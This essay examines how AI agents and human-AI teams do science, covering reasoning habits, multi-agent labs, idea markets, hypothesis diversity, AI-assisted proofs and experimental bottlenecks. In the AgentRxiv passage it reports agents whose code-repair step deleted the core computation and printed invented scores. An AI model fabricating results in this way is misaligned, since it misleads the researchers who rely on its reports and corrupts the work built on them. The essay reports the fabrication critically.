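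Researchers found questions and answers in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 35 percentage points more often than in its ordinary counterpart's, and shifts of viewpoint 21 points more often, even after controlling for length. Most of the conversational habits they studied were also more common on harder problems. The researchers call this pattern a "society of thought".

To test whether the habits improve the answers, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a much smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used a tool that splits this activity into 32,768 features, each tending to accompany a particular kind of text. One feature was active on words expressing a speaker's surprise, such as "Oh!". The team strengthened or suppressed it while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution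 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

| Surprise feature | Countdown problems solved |
|---|---|
| Suppressed | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the feature made all four conversational habits more frequent. The model also checked its results about six more times per problem.

In another experiment, the team trained a small model on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Questions, answers and conflicts of viewpoint became more common even though the team didn't reward them. Before this training, the team taught some copies of the model with dialogues between several characters and others with monologues, using correct solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps of training, the dialogue group solved about 38% of problems and the monologue group 28%. For a second small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. In the first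 model, dialogue seems mainly to have sped up learning, since a copy with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up.

These are good experiments, but they do not clearly show that a society causes the improvement. Strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Most of the large gain therefore came from something particular to surprise, which might simply make a model stop and check its work, as a careful person does alone. Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis counts against this explanation because it attributes only about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar strategies, but it relies on another model's counts of those strategies.

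Evans and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. The experiments that changed this structure used small models and mostly one arithmetic game, and the evidence for large models is correlational.

Calling one model's reasoning a society also creates a problem. By that standard, the single model that disproved Erdős's conjecture is an example of collective discovery, and it is hard to imagine a result that would support the individual account. The voices in one model's reasoning also share the same training. Whether several separate agents do better than one is a different question.

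### The Virtual Lab

Researchers at Stanford and CZ Biohub, a research institute in San Francisco, have built a team of agents modelled on a human laboratory. Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) explains that a person gives a problem to a lead agent, which decides what expertise the project needs and creates the other agents. One agent always acts as a critic. The agents meet as a group and individually with the lead agent, and many meetings can run at once. People can read the transcripts and redirect the work.

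The researchers asked this Virtual Lab to design proteins that attach to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The lead agent created an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist. The agents chose to work on nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, because programs can model small molecules more reliably. They modified four existing nanobodies instead of inventing new ones.

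A commentary by Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, describes the procedure the agents built. One program estimated which mutations a protein could plausibly tolerate. A version of AlphaFold predicted how each altered nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein, and a third program estimated how strongly the two would bind. The agents combined these results into a single score and used it to choose 92 candidates.

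In the laboratory, bacteria produced more than 90% of the candidates in soluble form, so the mutations had not ruined the proteins. Two candidates gained the ability to attach to recent variants, one to JN.1 and KP.3 and the other to JN.1. Both also attached to the original Wuhan strain. The commentary lists what still needed testing, including whether the nanobodies block infection and whether they are safe. Two out of 92 is a low success rate, but the agents needed only a few days for the design work, and two promising candidates are enough to continue with.

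CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* reports that people contributed about 1% of the words in the agents' conversations. Their role was larger than this suggests, because they chose the problem, gave guidance at important moments, supplied software that the agents asked for and did all the laboratory work.

Project leaders John Pak and James Zou told CZ Biohub that agents with different roles got better results than a single agent. Zou also found that the critic reduced the number of false statements. The commentary adds that agents without specialised roles repeated the same arguments and often failed to settle on a plan, which suggests that organisation matters more than the number of agents. But neither article gives figures for these comparisons or mentions whether the single agent had as much computing time. A team that holds hundreds of discussions uses far more computing time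 than one agent answering once, which could explain some of its advantage.

### Agents that read one another's papers

The agents in the Virtual Lab all belong to one team. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) connects several teams through an online archive, like those where scientists post papers before peer review. Each team has agents in roles such as PhD student, postdoc and professor. The team reads earlier work, runs experiments and posts a paper that other teams can use immediately.

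The laboratories had to find better ways of instructing a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to solve a set of 500 mathematics problems. Without special instructions, the model solved 70.2%. One laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row, consulting five earlier papers from the archive each time, and its best method reached 78.2%. When Schmidgall and Moor repeated the experiment without access to the archive, accuracy stopped improving at about 73.8%.

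This 4.4-point difference is the most striking result, but it came from a single laboratory reading its own papers. It shows that having a record of its earlier work helped the laboratory, and does not show the value of a community.

Schmidgall and Moor tested sharing between laboratories by running three at the same time:

| | One laboratory | Three laboratories sharing papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 40 | 120 |
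| Total cost | $92 | $280 |
| Score of the best method | 78.2% | 79.8% |

Together, the three made progress sooner and ended slightly higher, but cost three times as much. Some of their work overlapped because they could not see one another's experiments until the papers appeared.

Schmidgall and Moor also ran three laboratories that did not share, which allows a fairer comparison. These averaged 77.4%, compared with 78.7% for the three that shared. If all six cost about the same to run, sharing added 1.3 points, or six or seven problems out of 500. With so few laboratories, that difference could be luck. The comparison also does not show whether one laboratory would have done just as well by writing 120 papers in a row.

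The discoveries were modest. Schmidgall and Moor describe the better ones as mostly variations on known methods. The first laboratory's best method has a model reason about a problem in several ways, then combines the answers using signs of the model's confidence. Across five language models, this raised the average score on medical questions from 79.6% to 85.6%. On the mathematics problems it was designed for, the average rose only from 82.3% to 83.3%, and on graduate-level science questions it fell slightly.

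The agents also made up results. When an experiment's code failed, the system's code-repair component sometimes deleted the central step and printed a realistic but invented score. Schmidgall and Moor had people check the code and output behind every score they reported. In a larger community without such checks, other laboratories could start building on a false result within minutes. Even accurately reported results can mislead the whole community if they happen to point the wrong way, as in Zollman's simulations.

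### Markets for ideas and failures

Much larger groups of agents have achieved far more. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a large deployment of agents running on the most advanced models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. This is the best example so far of many agents making a breakthrough. It does not show that the agents needed to collaborate, since a large group can also succeed because each member tries something different and one of them is right.

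Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, expect future communities to include agents from many companies and universities, all competing for the same laboratories. Agents will produce hypotheses at almost no cost, while experiments will stay expensive, so the community will need a way to decide which ideas to test. They propose a market in which an idea passes through four stages:

1. **Registration.** The agent that has the idea records a coded version of it, which proves later who had it first.
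2. **Forecasting.** Other agents bet computing credits on whether the idea is sound and practical, and their bets set its price.
3. **Sale.** A laboratory buys the right to test the idea.
4. **Payment.** If the experiment succeeds, an automatic contract pays a share of the proceeds to the originator.

The results of failed experiments are harder to sell. A buyer must see a result to judge its worth, but then has no reason to pay for it. Under one proposal, institutions would publish coded descriptions of the experiments they have run. An agent planning the same experiment would find the match and could pay for the details. The seller would put down a deposit and lose it if an audit found the result was false.

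The market would hold back part of a discovery's earnings until an independent laboratory had repeated the work, to discourage unreliable findings. The agents checking the work would be chosen at random and would not know whose it was. Auctions would sell equipment and materials together, so that an agent could not win time on an instrument and then fail to get the chemicals it needed. Some theories may take decades to show their value, so funders would pay for these afterwards, based on records of which later discoveries had drawn on them.

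These proposed rules involve trade-offs. Requiring independent replication would help with invented results like those in AgentRxiv, but charging for results would give up some of the openness that Polanyi's argument relied on. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that deposits would favour rich institutions. They also cite evidence that records of failure speed up agents' work by ruling out dead ends, but can keep agents from returning to ideas that might work under slightly different conditions.

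A more basic weakness of the forecasting stage is that agents with a shared blind spot will put a low price on the unusual idea the community most needs to test. Tomašev and colleagues support such markets only with safeguards against this problem.

### The hypothesis hivemind

As in Kitcher's model, variety matters for the whole community and not just for its forecasts. In an experiment they call the "hypothesis hivemind", Bisht and colleagues tested how much variety different AI models provide.

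The study tested twelve models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, on 102 recent papers, 50 on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In the first task, each model read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out the hypothesis behind them. In the second, it read the full paper and proposed a new hypothesis to extend the work. Each model did both tasks ten times per paper, producing 24,480 hypotheses.

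A program then turned each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Bisht and colleagues calculated how similar the lists were. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction. For the new hypotheses, the averages were:

| Pairs of hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Same paper, different models from one company | 0.66 | 0.71 |
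| Same paper, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Switching to another company's model therefore added only a little more variety than asking the same model again. On the first task, which has a right answer, the similarities between different companies' models were 0.77 and 0.81. Bisht and colleagues had expected the open-ended task to produce much more varied answers than the first.

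They also used the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different items a set contains. Ten identical hypotheses score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10. Partly similar hypotheses fall in between. For just two hypotheses with similarity s, the score is:

V = 1 / (a<sup>a</sup> × b<sup>b</sup>), where a = (1 + s)/2 and b = (1 − s)/2

If s is 0.64, then a is 0.82 and b is 0.18, and the score is 1.6, meaning the two hypotheses count as 1.6 ideas. For larger sets, the calculation uses all the similarities at once.

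| Ten hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| From one model, about one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| From ten models, about one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| About ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Replacing one model with ten adds less than one effectively distinct hypothesis in either field. The last row gives a more realistic maximum score than 10, because even hypotheses about unrelated papers share some scientific language. Using ten models instead of one closes about a fifth of the gap to that maximum in materials science and a tenth in biology.

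Bisht and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from a stage of training in which developers adjust models towards answers that human raters prefer. Earlier research found that this stage reduces variety. But Bisht and colleagues did not test versions of the models from before this stage, so the similarity could also come from the models having learned from much the same literature.

The study also didn't have human scientists do the tasks for comparison. Ten biologists who read the same paper might suggest similar extensions too. The closest human comparison that Bisht and colleagues cite is a test of connecting remote ideas. Leading models scored below the average of the better half of the human participants, but could still have done better than a typical person. The similarity measure is also crude, since "this drug speeds up the reaction" and "this drug slows down the reaction"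 use nearly the same words but make opposite predictions.

### Where variety could come from

The experiment gave every model the same instructions and the same paper, but a real community of agents could vary both. The simplest change is to assign roles, as the Virtual Lab does. Agents acting as an immunologist and a critic may notice different things even if they run on the same model. However, the reports on the Virtual Lab describe better plans and fewer mistakes, not a wider range of hypotheses. Bisht and colleagues doubt that critics widen the range much, because an agent that reviews and ranks ideas can choose only among those the model has already produced.

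AI agents are easier to divide among competing methods than human scientists are. In Kitcher's account, ambition leads some chemists to take the less promising route, whereas the person running a group of agents can order four out of ten to take it. This solves the problem when somebody can list the possible methods in advance, but it is less useful when nobody, human or AI, has listed the right one.

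Changing the training might make such ideas more likely. Bisht and colleagues point to methods that teach a model to reflect the whole range of its raters' preferences instead of the most popular ones. These methods would need many expert raters who disagree with one another, because a model cannot learn variety from people who all favour the same approach. Developers could also reward models for suggesting hypotheses that are not already in the public register that Bisht and colleagues propose. They would need to test quality as well, because a model could otherwise earn the reward with hypotheses that are new but wrong.

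Different data may be a more dependable source of variety. Two copies of one model that start with the same hypothesis have reason to diverge once one has data from a laboratory's unpublished failures and the other has an unexpected result from a different experiment. Human scientists differ partly because they have worked in different places and seen different things go wrong. A community of agents could develop similar differences if its members worked with separate laboratories for a while before sharing their findings, and if they revised their views when the evidence warranted it.

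## Do results improve when humans take part?

Human scientists have varied experience, which is one reason to expect them to improve research that an AI would otherwise do alone. The main disagreement between the autonomous and collaborative views is whether they do. Settling it requires comparing a person and an AI working together with the person alone and the AI alone on the same task. Researchers have mostly made this comparison outside science.

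### When the pair does worse than the AI

A human–AI pair can outperform the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone, in which case the person's involvement makes the results worse.

A 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Pairs generally did better than either partner alone when the person was the stronger one, perhaps because people who know a subject well can tell when to trust the AI.

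The human-AI pairs did worse on decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, and better on creative tasks, such as writing. The average creative gain was 0.19 standard deviations, but only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative tasks, and the true effect could have been zero. Research includes both kinds of work, since inventing a hypothesis is creative and choosing which one to test is a decision.

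Nearly all the AI systems in these experiments are now obsolete, but some later studies found similar patterns. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, slightly more than the 74% scored by those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it.

In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford, experts who did not know the source of each idea rated an AI's proposals for language-model research as more novel than those of human specialists. Proposals that one of the researchers picked from the AI's output scored higher overall than those the AI ranked highest, so human selection seemed to help. In a follow-up, 43 specialists each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Once the ideas had been carried out, ratings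 fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's lead disappeared. Ratings of untested proposals are therefore a poor guide to whether people or AI do better research.

### How people lost their advantage in chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and for some time such partnerships were stronger than computers alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov thought they won because they were good at directing their programs to examine the right positions.

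That advantage depended on how often the programs were wrong. Suppose a player overrules the program on 20 moves and makes a good move 12 times. If the program would have chosen well in 9 of those 20 positions, the player gains 3 good moves. If a newer program would have chosen well in 15 of them, the same player, with the same skill, loses 3.

Chess programs are now so much stronger than any human that overruling them is usually a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use programs, nearly all top games end in draws, so a skilled human has little chance to show any advantage. Nobody measured exactly when human help stopped being an advantage, because large tournaments mixing humans and programs became rare.

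Research could follow the same pattern where people mainly correct an AI's reasoning. But scientists may also know about unpublished failures, an advantage that better reasoning alone will not remove. Chess players have no such advantage because both see the whole board.

### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, the online conference in October 2025 where Trehan and Chopra's one successful paper appeared, collected unusually detailed information on how people and AI divide research. Papers could come from any field and have human co-authors, but the AI listed as first author had to have contributed substantially to planning, carrying out and writing up the work (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*).

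The authors had to estimate how much of the work the AI had done at four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing the paper. They chose one of four categories for each stage:

| Category | Who did the work |
|---|---|
| A | People did at least 95% |
| B | People did 50–95% |
| C | AI did 50–95% |
| D | AI did at least 95% |

The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. A human expert then read each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, and the organisers accepted 48.

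Papers in category D at all four stages made up 23.3% of the complete submissions but only 14.9% of the accepted papers. Their acceptance rate was about 12%, compared with about 21% for the rest. However, the numbers are small. If autonomy made no difference, one would expect about 11 of these papers to be accepted. About seven were, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twelve.

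The difference almost disappears under a looser definition of autonomy. Papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of acceptances. If human involvement helped, a modest amount seems to have been enough.

Bianchi and colleagues write that the pattern in these results suggests better work "tended to include greater human involvement", and later that accepted papers had more human guidance than rejected ones. They don't claim in either statement that the guidance made the papers better.

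Any difference in quality may not be due to human help, because authors chose how much to leave to the AI. Somebody curious about what an AI could do in an afternoon might submit whatever it produced, while a specialist with a good question might work with the AI for weeks. The specialist's paper could have been better even if the AI had done everything after receiving the question. People may also step in mainly when a project is going badly, which would make human help look harmful. The organisers also do not say that they hid the authors' estimates from the reviewers.

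Acceptance was also an imperfect measure of quality, because the AI reviewers decided which papers a human would see. Gemini's scores differed from the human experts' by an average of 2.73 points on a six-point scale. Gemini's review described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had reported only their positive results.

### The mistakes people had to catch

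Many of the AI authors' mistakes were basic. An automated check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of the papers. One paper contradicted itself about which gene best predicted the course of a disease. Human co-authors also complained of faulty code and exaggerated conclusions. The economist Min Min Fong, whose team studied car towing in San Francisco, found that the AI kept giving the wrong date for a change in the city's rules.

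A careful person can correct such errors, but a better AI system can too. ScientistTwo's checking agents, for example, removed the invented references from its papers. Poor judgement about what to study may be harder to fix. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, says in Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important".

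One of the three top papers came from a more promising division of labour. Silvia Terragni, an engineer at the freelancing company Upwork, told ChatGPT about the kinds of problems her company deals with and asked it for ideas. She recognised that one of its suggestions, a study of job marketplaces, was worth pursuing, and that study later won.

The models at the conference are now more than a year old, and newer systems have produced better papers both with and without people. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist, which can work alone or with a researcher. A paper that people wrote with its help got into the main programme of a conference on artificial life, whereas The AI Scientist's earlier paper had only got into a workshop. The two papers also differed in topic, venue and software, so the comparison can't show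 whether human help made the difference. Lange and colleagues do think, however, that fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius", meaning they tend to stay close to their starting ideas.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result that people and AI have produced together is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers occur. One way to state it uses a weighted count of primes. For every power of a prime p up to some number X, add log p, and call the total ψ(X). Up to 10, the powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so the total is 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7, or about 7.8. The total stays close to X, and the hypothesis says that the error is never much larger than √X. For some constant C and every X from 2 upwards:

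|ψ(X) − X| ≤ C × √X × (log X)²

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

Alpöge, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler "toy" setting, and guided the work to the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me".

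His example starts from a method by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. The method limits how many points satisfy an equation by constructing a function that is zero m times over at each of them. If there are N points and the function can have at most D zeros in total, then:

m × N ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m

A larger m therefore gives a tighter limit. Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers because finding them normally involves differentiation. The work in the toy setting suggested using a chain of operations called theta lifts instead, and Claude proposed giving the chain √X links. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

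Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he had secretly planned since his student days to work on the Riemann Hypothesis and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, concludes that current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from someone with this preparation.

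That may be right, but although Alpöge contributed a lot, that does not show his contribution was necessary. Marcus's view has some support, because when Anthropic earlier asked Claude to try the problem, it produced a new partial result but no proof. However, Alpöge's timeline of the ideas behind the proof begins on 6 October, with a result that OpenAI had announced, so an AI working alone after that date would have had more to build on than Claude did.

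Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. The draft was unfinished, and Vakil had posted it a year earlier than planned. The comparison is still striking because Alpöge and Claude had finished a proof, while Masullo had not.

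People and machines also shared the checking. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent proof checkers accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that he ran his own checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

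### Spanning trees and signatures

People seem to have contributed much less to another result that month. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had long known a method whose average running time grows in proportion to the number of links, but it relied on random choices. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one that needs no randomness. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem, already cites it. In a statement that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted on his blog, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

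The third case comes from cryptography. HAWK was a proposed US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers should be unable to forge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that its researchers found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. The model worked mostly autonomously for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. The attack roughly halves HAWK's key strength. For example, a key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take only 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme (The Hacker News, 2026).

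The researchers also published some of their instructions to the model, from this project and a similar one on another cipher. Willison (2026) quotes several, which contain hardly any cryptography. In one, the researchers complain that models assume the problem is impossible and "don't try". In others, they tell the model not to change its target and to find something worth publishing. A simple program could send such messages, but somebody had to recognise that the first answers were not good enough.

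The table compares these results with ripasudil, the drug that Robin proposed for macular degeneration.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who had the main idea | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Mathematicians, using several proof-checking programs |
| Minimum spanning trees | People, who had worked on it for decades | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Khanna, Putterman and Song |
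| Attack on HAWK | Apparently Anthropic's researchers | Mainly Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic and HAWK's designers |
| Ripasudil | People chose the disease, and Robin chose the process to target | Robin, drawing on published work | People, in cell experiments only |

People set the general problem in all four cases, and AI supplied at least a large part of the main idea. But these cases are all successes, so they don't show how often either arrangement fails. The people describing the contributions may also have reasons to favour one side. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and other scientists may be reluctant to admit how little they did. Their wording varies too. The paper on the related network problem says that OpenAI's models "assisted with the development of some proofs", which could describe a small or a large contribution. Timestamped transcripts like Yin's would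 be more reliable than statements written afterwards, especially since Dunbar's biologists forgot how much their colleagues had contributed.

### A fair test

A randomised experiment could show whether people improve the results. The organisers would collect a large number of unsolved problems and assign each at random to AI alone, to people with the same AI, or to people alone. All three groups would have the same deadline, and the two with AI would have the same computing budget. The organisers would also have to choose the participants at random from qualified volunteers, because a trial with only exceptional partners like Alpöge would not show what most scientists can do.

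Judges would assess finished work without knowing which group had produced it, and every unsolved problem would count as a failure. In mathematics, proof checkers could do much of the judging. In biology, one laboratory could test all the proposals, identified only by code numbers. An editor might have to rewrite everything in a common style so that judges couldn't recognise an AI's prose.

The experiment would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs roughly this many problems:

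n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If AI alone solved 30% of the problems and people with AI solved 40%, n would be about 350. For breakthroughs, the rates might be about 1% and 2%, and n would be about 2,300. The experiment is therefore feasible for ordinary research problems but probably not for breakthroughs. If all three groups worked on every problem without seeing one another's work, n would be somewhat smaller because differences in difficulty would cancel out.

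Running the AI alone would be relatively easy. Torres cites a report that OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. It would be much harder to find several hundred experts willing to spend weeks on randomly chosen problems, half of them without AI.

The organisers should also record what people do. In *Puzzles to Paradigms*, a survey of human–agent collaboration in science, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that existing evaluations focus on whether a task succeeds and neglect how people and agents coordinate. The organisers could, for example, let some participants only choose among the AI's finished results and let others intervene at any point. If both groups did equally well, scientists could leave the AI alone until it finishes.

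As in chess, the answer might hold only for the models tested. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether the benefit of human help was shrinking. If the benefit disappeared in mathematics but persisted in biology, this would suggest that people were mainly supplying knowledge the AI lacked. Researchers could test this by giving the AI their laboratories' unpublished records.

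## Is thinking or testing the slow step?

How much AI can speed up science depends on which steps now take the most time. An autonomous AI that quickly produces good ideas could make science much faster if such ideas are scarce. But even an AI that had read every laboratory's unpublished records would have to wait for cells to grow. If experiments, getting equipment and putting results to use take most of the time, the pace will depend more on the institutions responsible for them.

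### Amdahl's formula

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a calculation has a limited effect, because the other parts take as long as before. His argument, which later writers turned into a formula, applies equally well to research projects:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated part, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose that thinking, which includes reading, planning and analysing data, takes 60% of a project, and that AI makes it 100 times faster. The speed-up is 1/(0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.5. A ten-month project would take about four months, nearly all of it spent on experiments, and an even faster AI would hardly help.

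| Share of the project spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up in biology, even after allowing for slow experiments and the other limits he describes. With thinking 100 times faster, the formula gives a tenfold speed-up only if thinking used to take 91% of the research time, which is hard to believe for laboratory biology.

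But the formula assumes that the experiments stay the same, and better ideas can make some unnecessary. If the AI in the ten-month project also chose experiments so well that it needed only half as many, testing would take two months instead of four, and the whole project would go nearly five times as fast. Amodei's prediction relies on gains like this. The formula also covers only one project, but AI might let the same scientists run several at once.

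It can also be too optimistic. A laboratory that used to have ten plausible ideas and now has a thousand must spend time choosing among them, and every bad choice wastes instrument time.

### Where checking is quick

Testing time varies enormously between fields. Checking a formal proof takes seconds, but Bisht and colleagues point out that calculating whether a new material would be stable takes hours, and trying to make it can take months. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each test in medicine as slow, expensive and only partly informative.

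Slow tests may also hold back how well AI systems think. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, so models improve fastest where a program can easily check the answers. The essayist cpwalker, in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, calls this the "verification gradient". One example in the essay is Kosmos, a research system from 2025, which was 85% accurate at analysing data but only 58% accurate at interpreting its combined results.

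Mathematics is at the fast end, and its prominent open problems are being resolved much faster than before. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. As of early December, 32 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

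An older estimate is similar in scale. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, the chance that a given problem is resolved in any six months is 1 − 0.5<sup>0.005</sup>, or about 0.35%. Out of 100 problems, the expected number resolved in that time is about a third of one.

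Mentions measure fame, so djbinder's list may favour old problems that are easy to state. It also gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as the hundredth problem. Still, no plausible reweighting would remove the jump. The count also helps address a doubt Gowers raised about the unit distance problem, where the AI found a counterexample rather than a proof. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

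The count omits failed attempts, but OpenAI's release of results in October gives some idea of how common they are. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, or 9%. It classed 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Most took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each published result cost about $1,100 to $11,000, which could easily be less than a mathematician's monthly salary.

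Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. For the rest, people had to do much of the checking, and OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. There are 722 papers to read, so reading has also become a slow step. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but has no doubt that mathematicians would find some uses if they understood the new ideas in all 372. People could leave the understanding to AI as well, he says, though he would rather they did not.

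### Proteins designed in two days

Biology has produced a good test of what happens when only the thinking gets faster. Most antibody drugs work by sticking to a particular protein in the body, and designing a new protein that sticks to a chosen target has usually taken specialists weeks or months. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes giving this job to two of the company's models. The models received long written instructions and access to the protein-design programs biologists already use. After that, people only approved requests for things like network access and kept the computers running.

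Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 of the designs. Of these, 354 stuck to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked.

| How Claude worked | Time allowed | Designs that stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, many targets at once | 48 hours | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, many targets at once | 48 hours | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target per session | 24 hours per target | 35.1% |
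| Typical human-led campaign | Usually days or weeks | 10–15% |

The last row is a loose comparison, because those campaigns had different targets and some targets are far easier than others. A better comparison is with the public design competitions that Adaptyv, one of the testing companies, had already held for several of the same proteins. For one of these proteins, TREM2, 80% of Claude's designs bound to it, against 38% of the comparable human entries. Claude also produced a stronger binder than the winner in five of six competitions.

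The laboratory work still took weeks. Suppose a specialist needs four weeks for the design and the laboratory tests take two more. If AI cuts the design to two days, the whole job takes 16 days instead of 42, a speed-up of 2.6. That is almost the same speed-up as in the first example of Amdahl's formula, though the AI did the design 14 times faster than the specialist.

Claude's higher success rate ought to help with the testing too. If a share h of designs work, the chance that at least one of n designs works is:

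1 − (1 − h)<sup>n</sup>

A laboratory would need to test 23 designs to have a 95% chance of at least one success when h is 12.5%, but only seven when h is 35.1%. This assumes the designs succeed or fail independently, which is not quite true, since all 90 designs against one difficult bacterial protein failed. A robot can test 23 designs in parallel in about the time it needs for seven, so better designs save a lot of money but perhaps not much time, unless they also save a whole round of testing.

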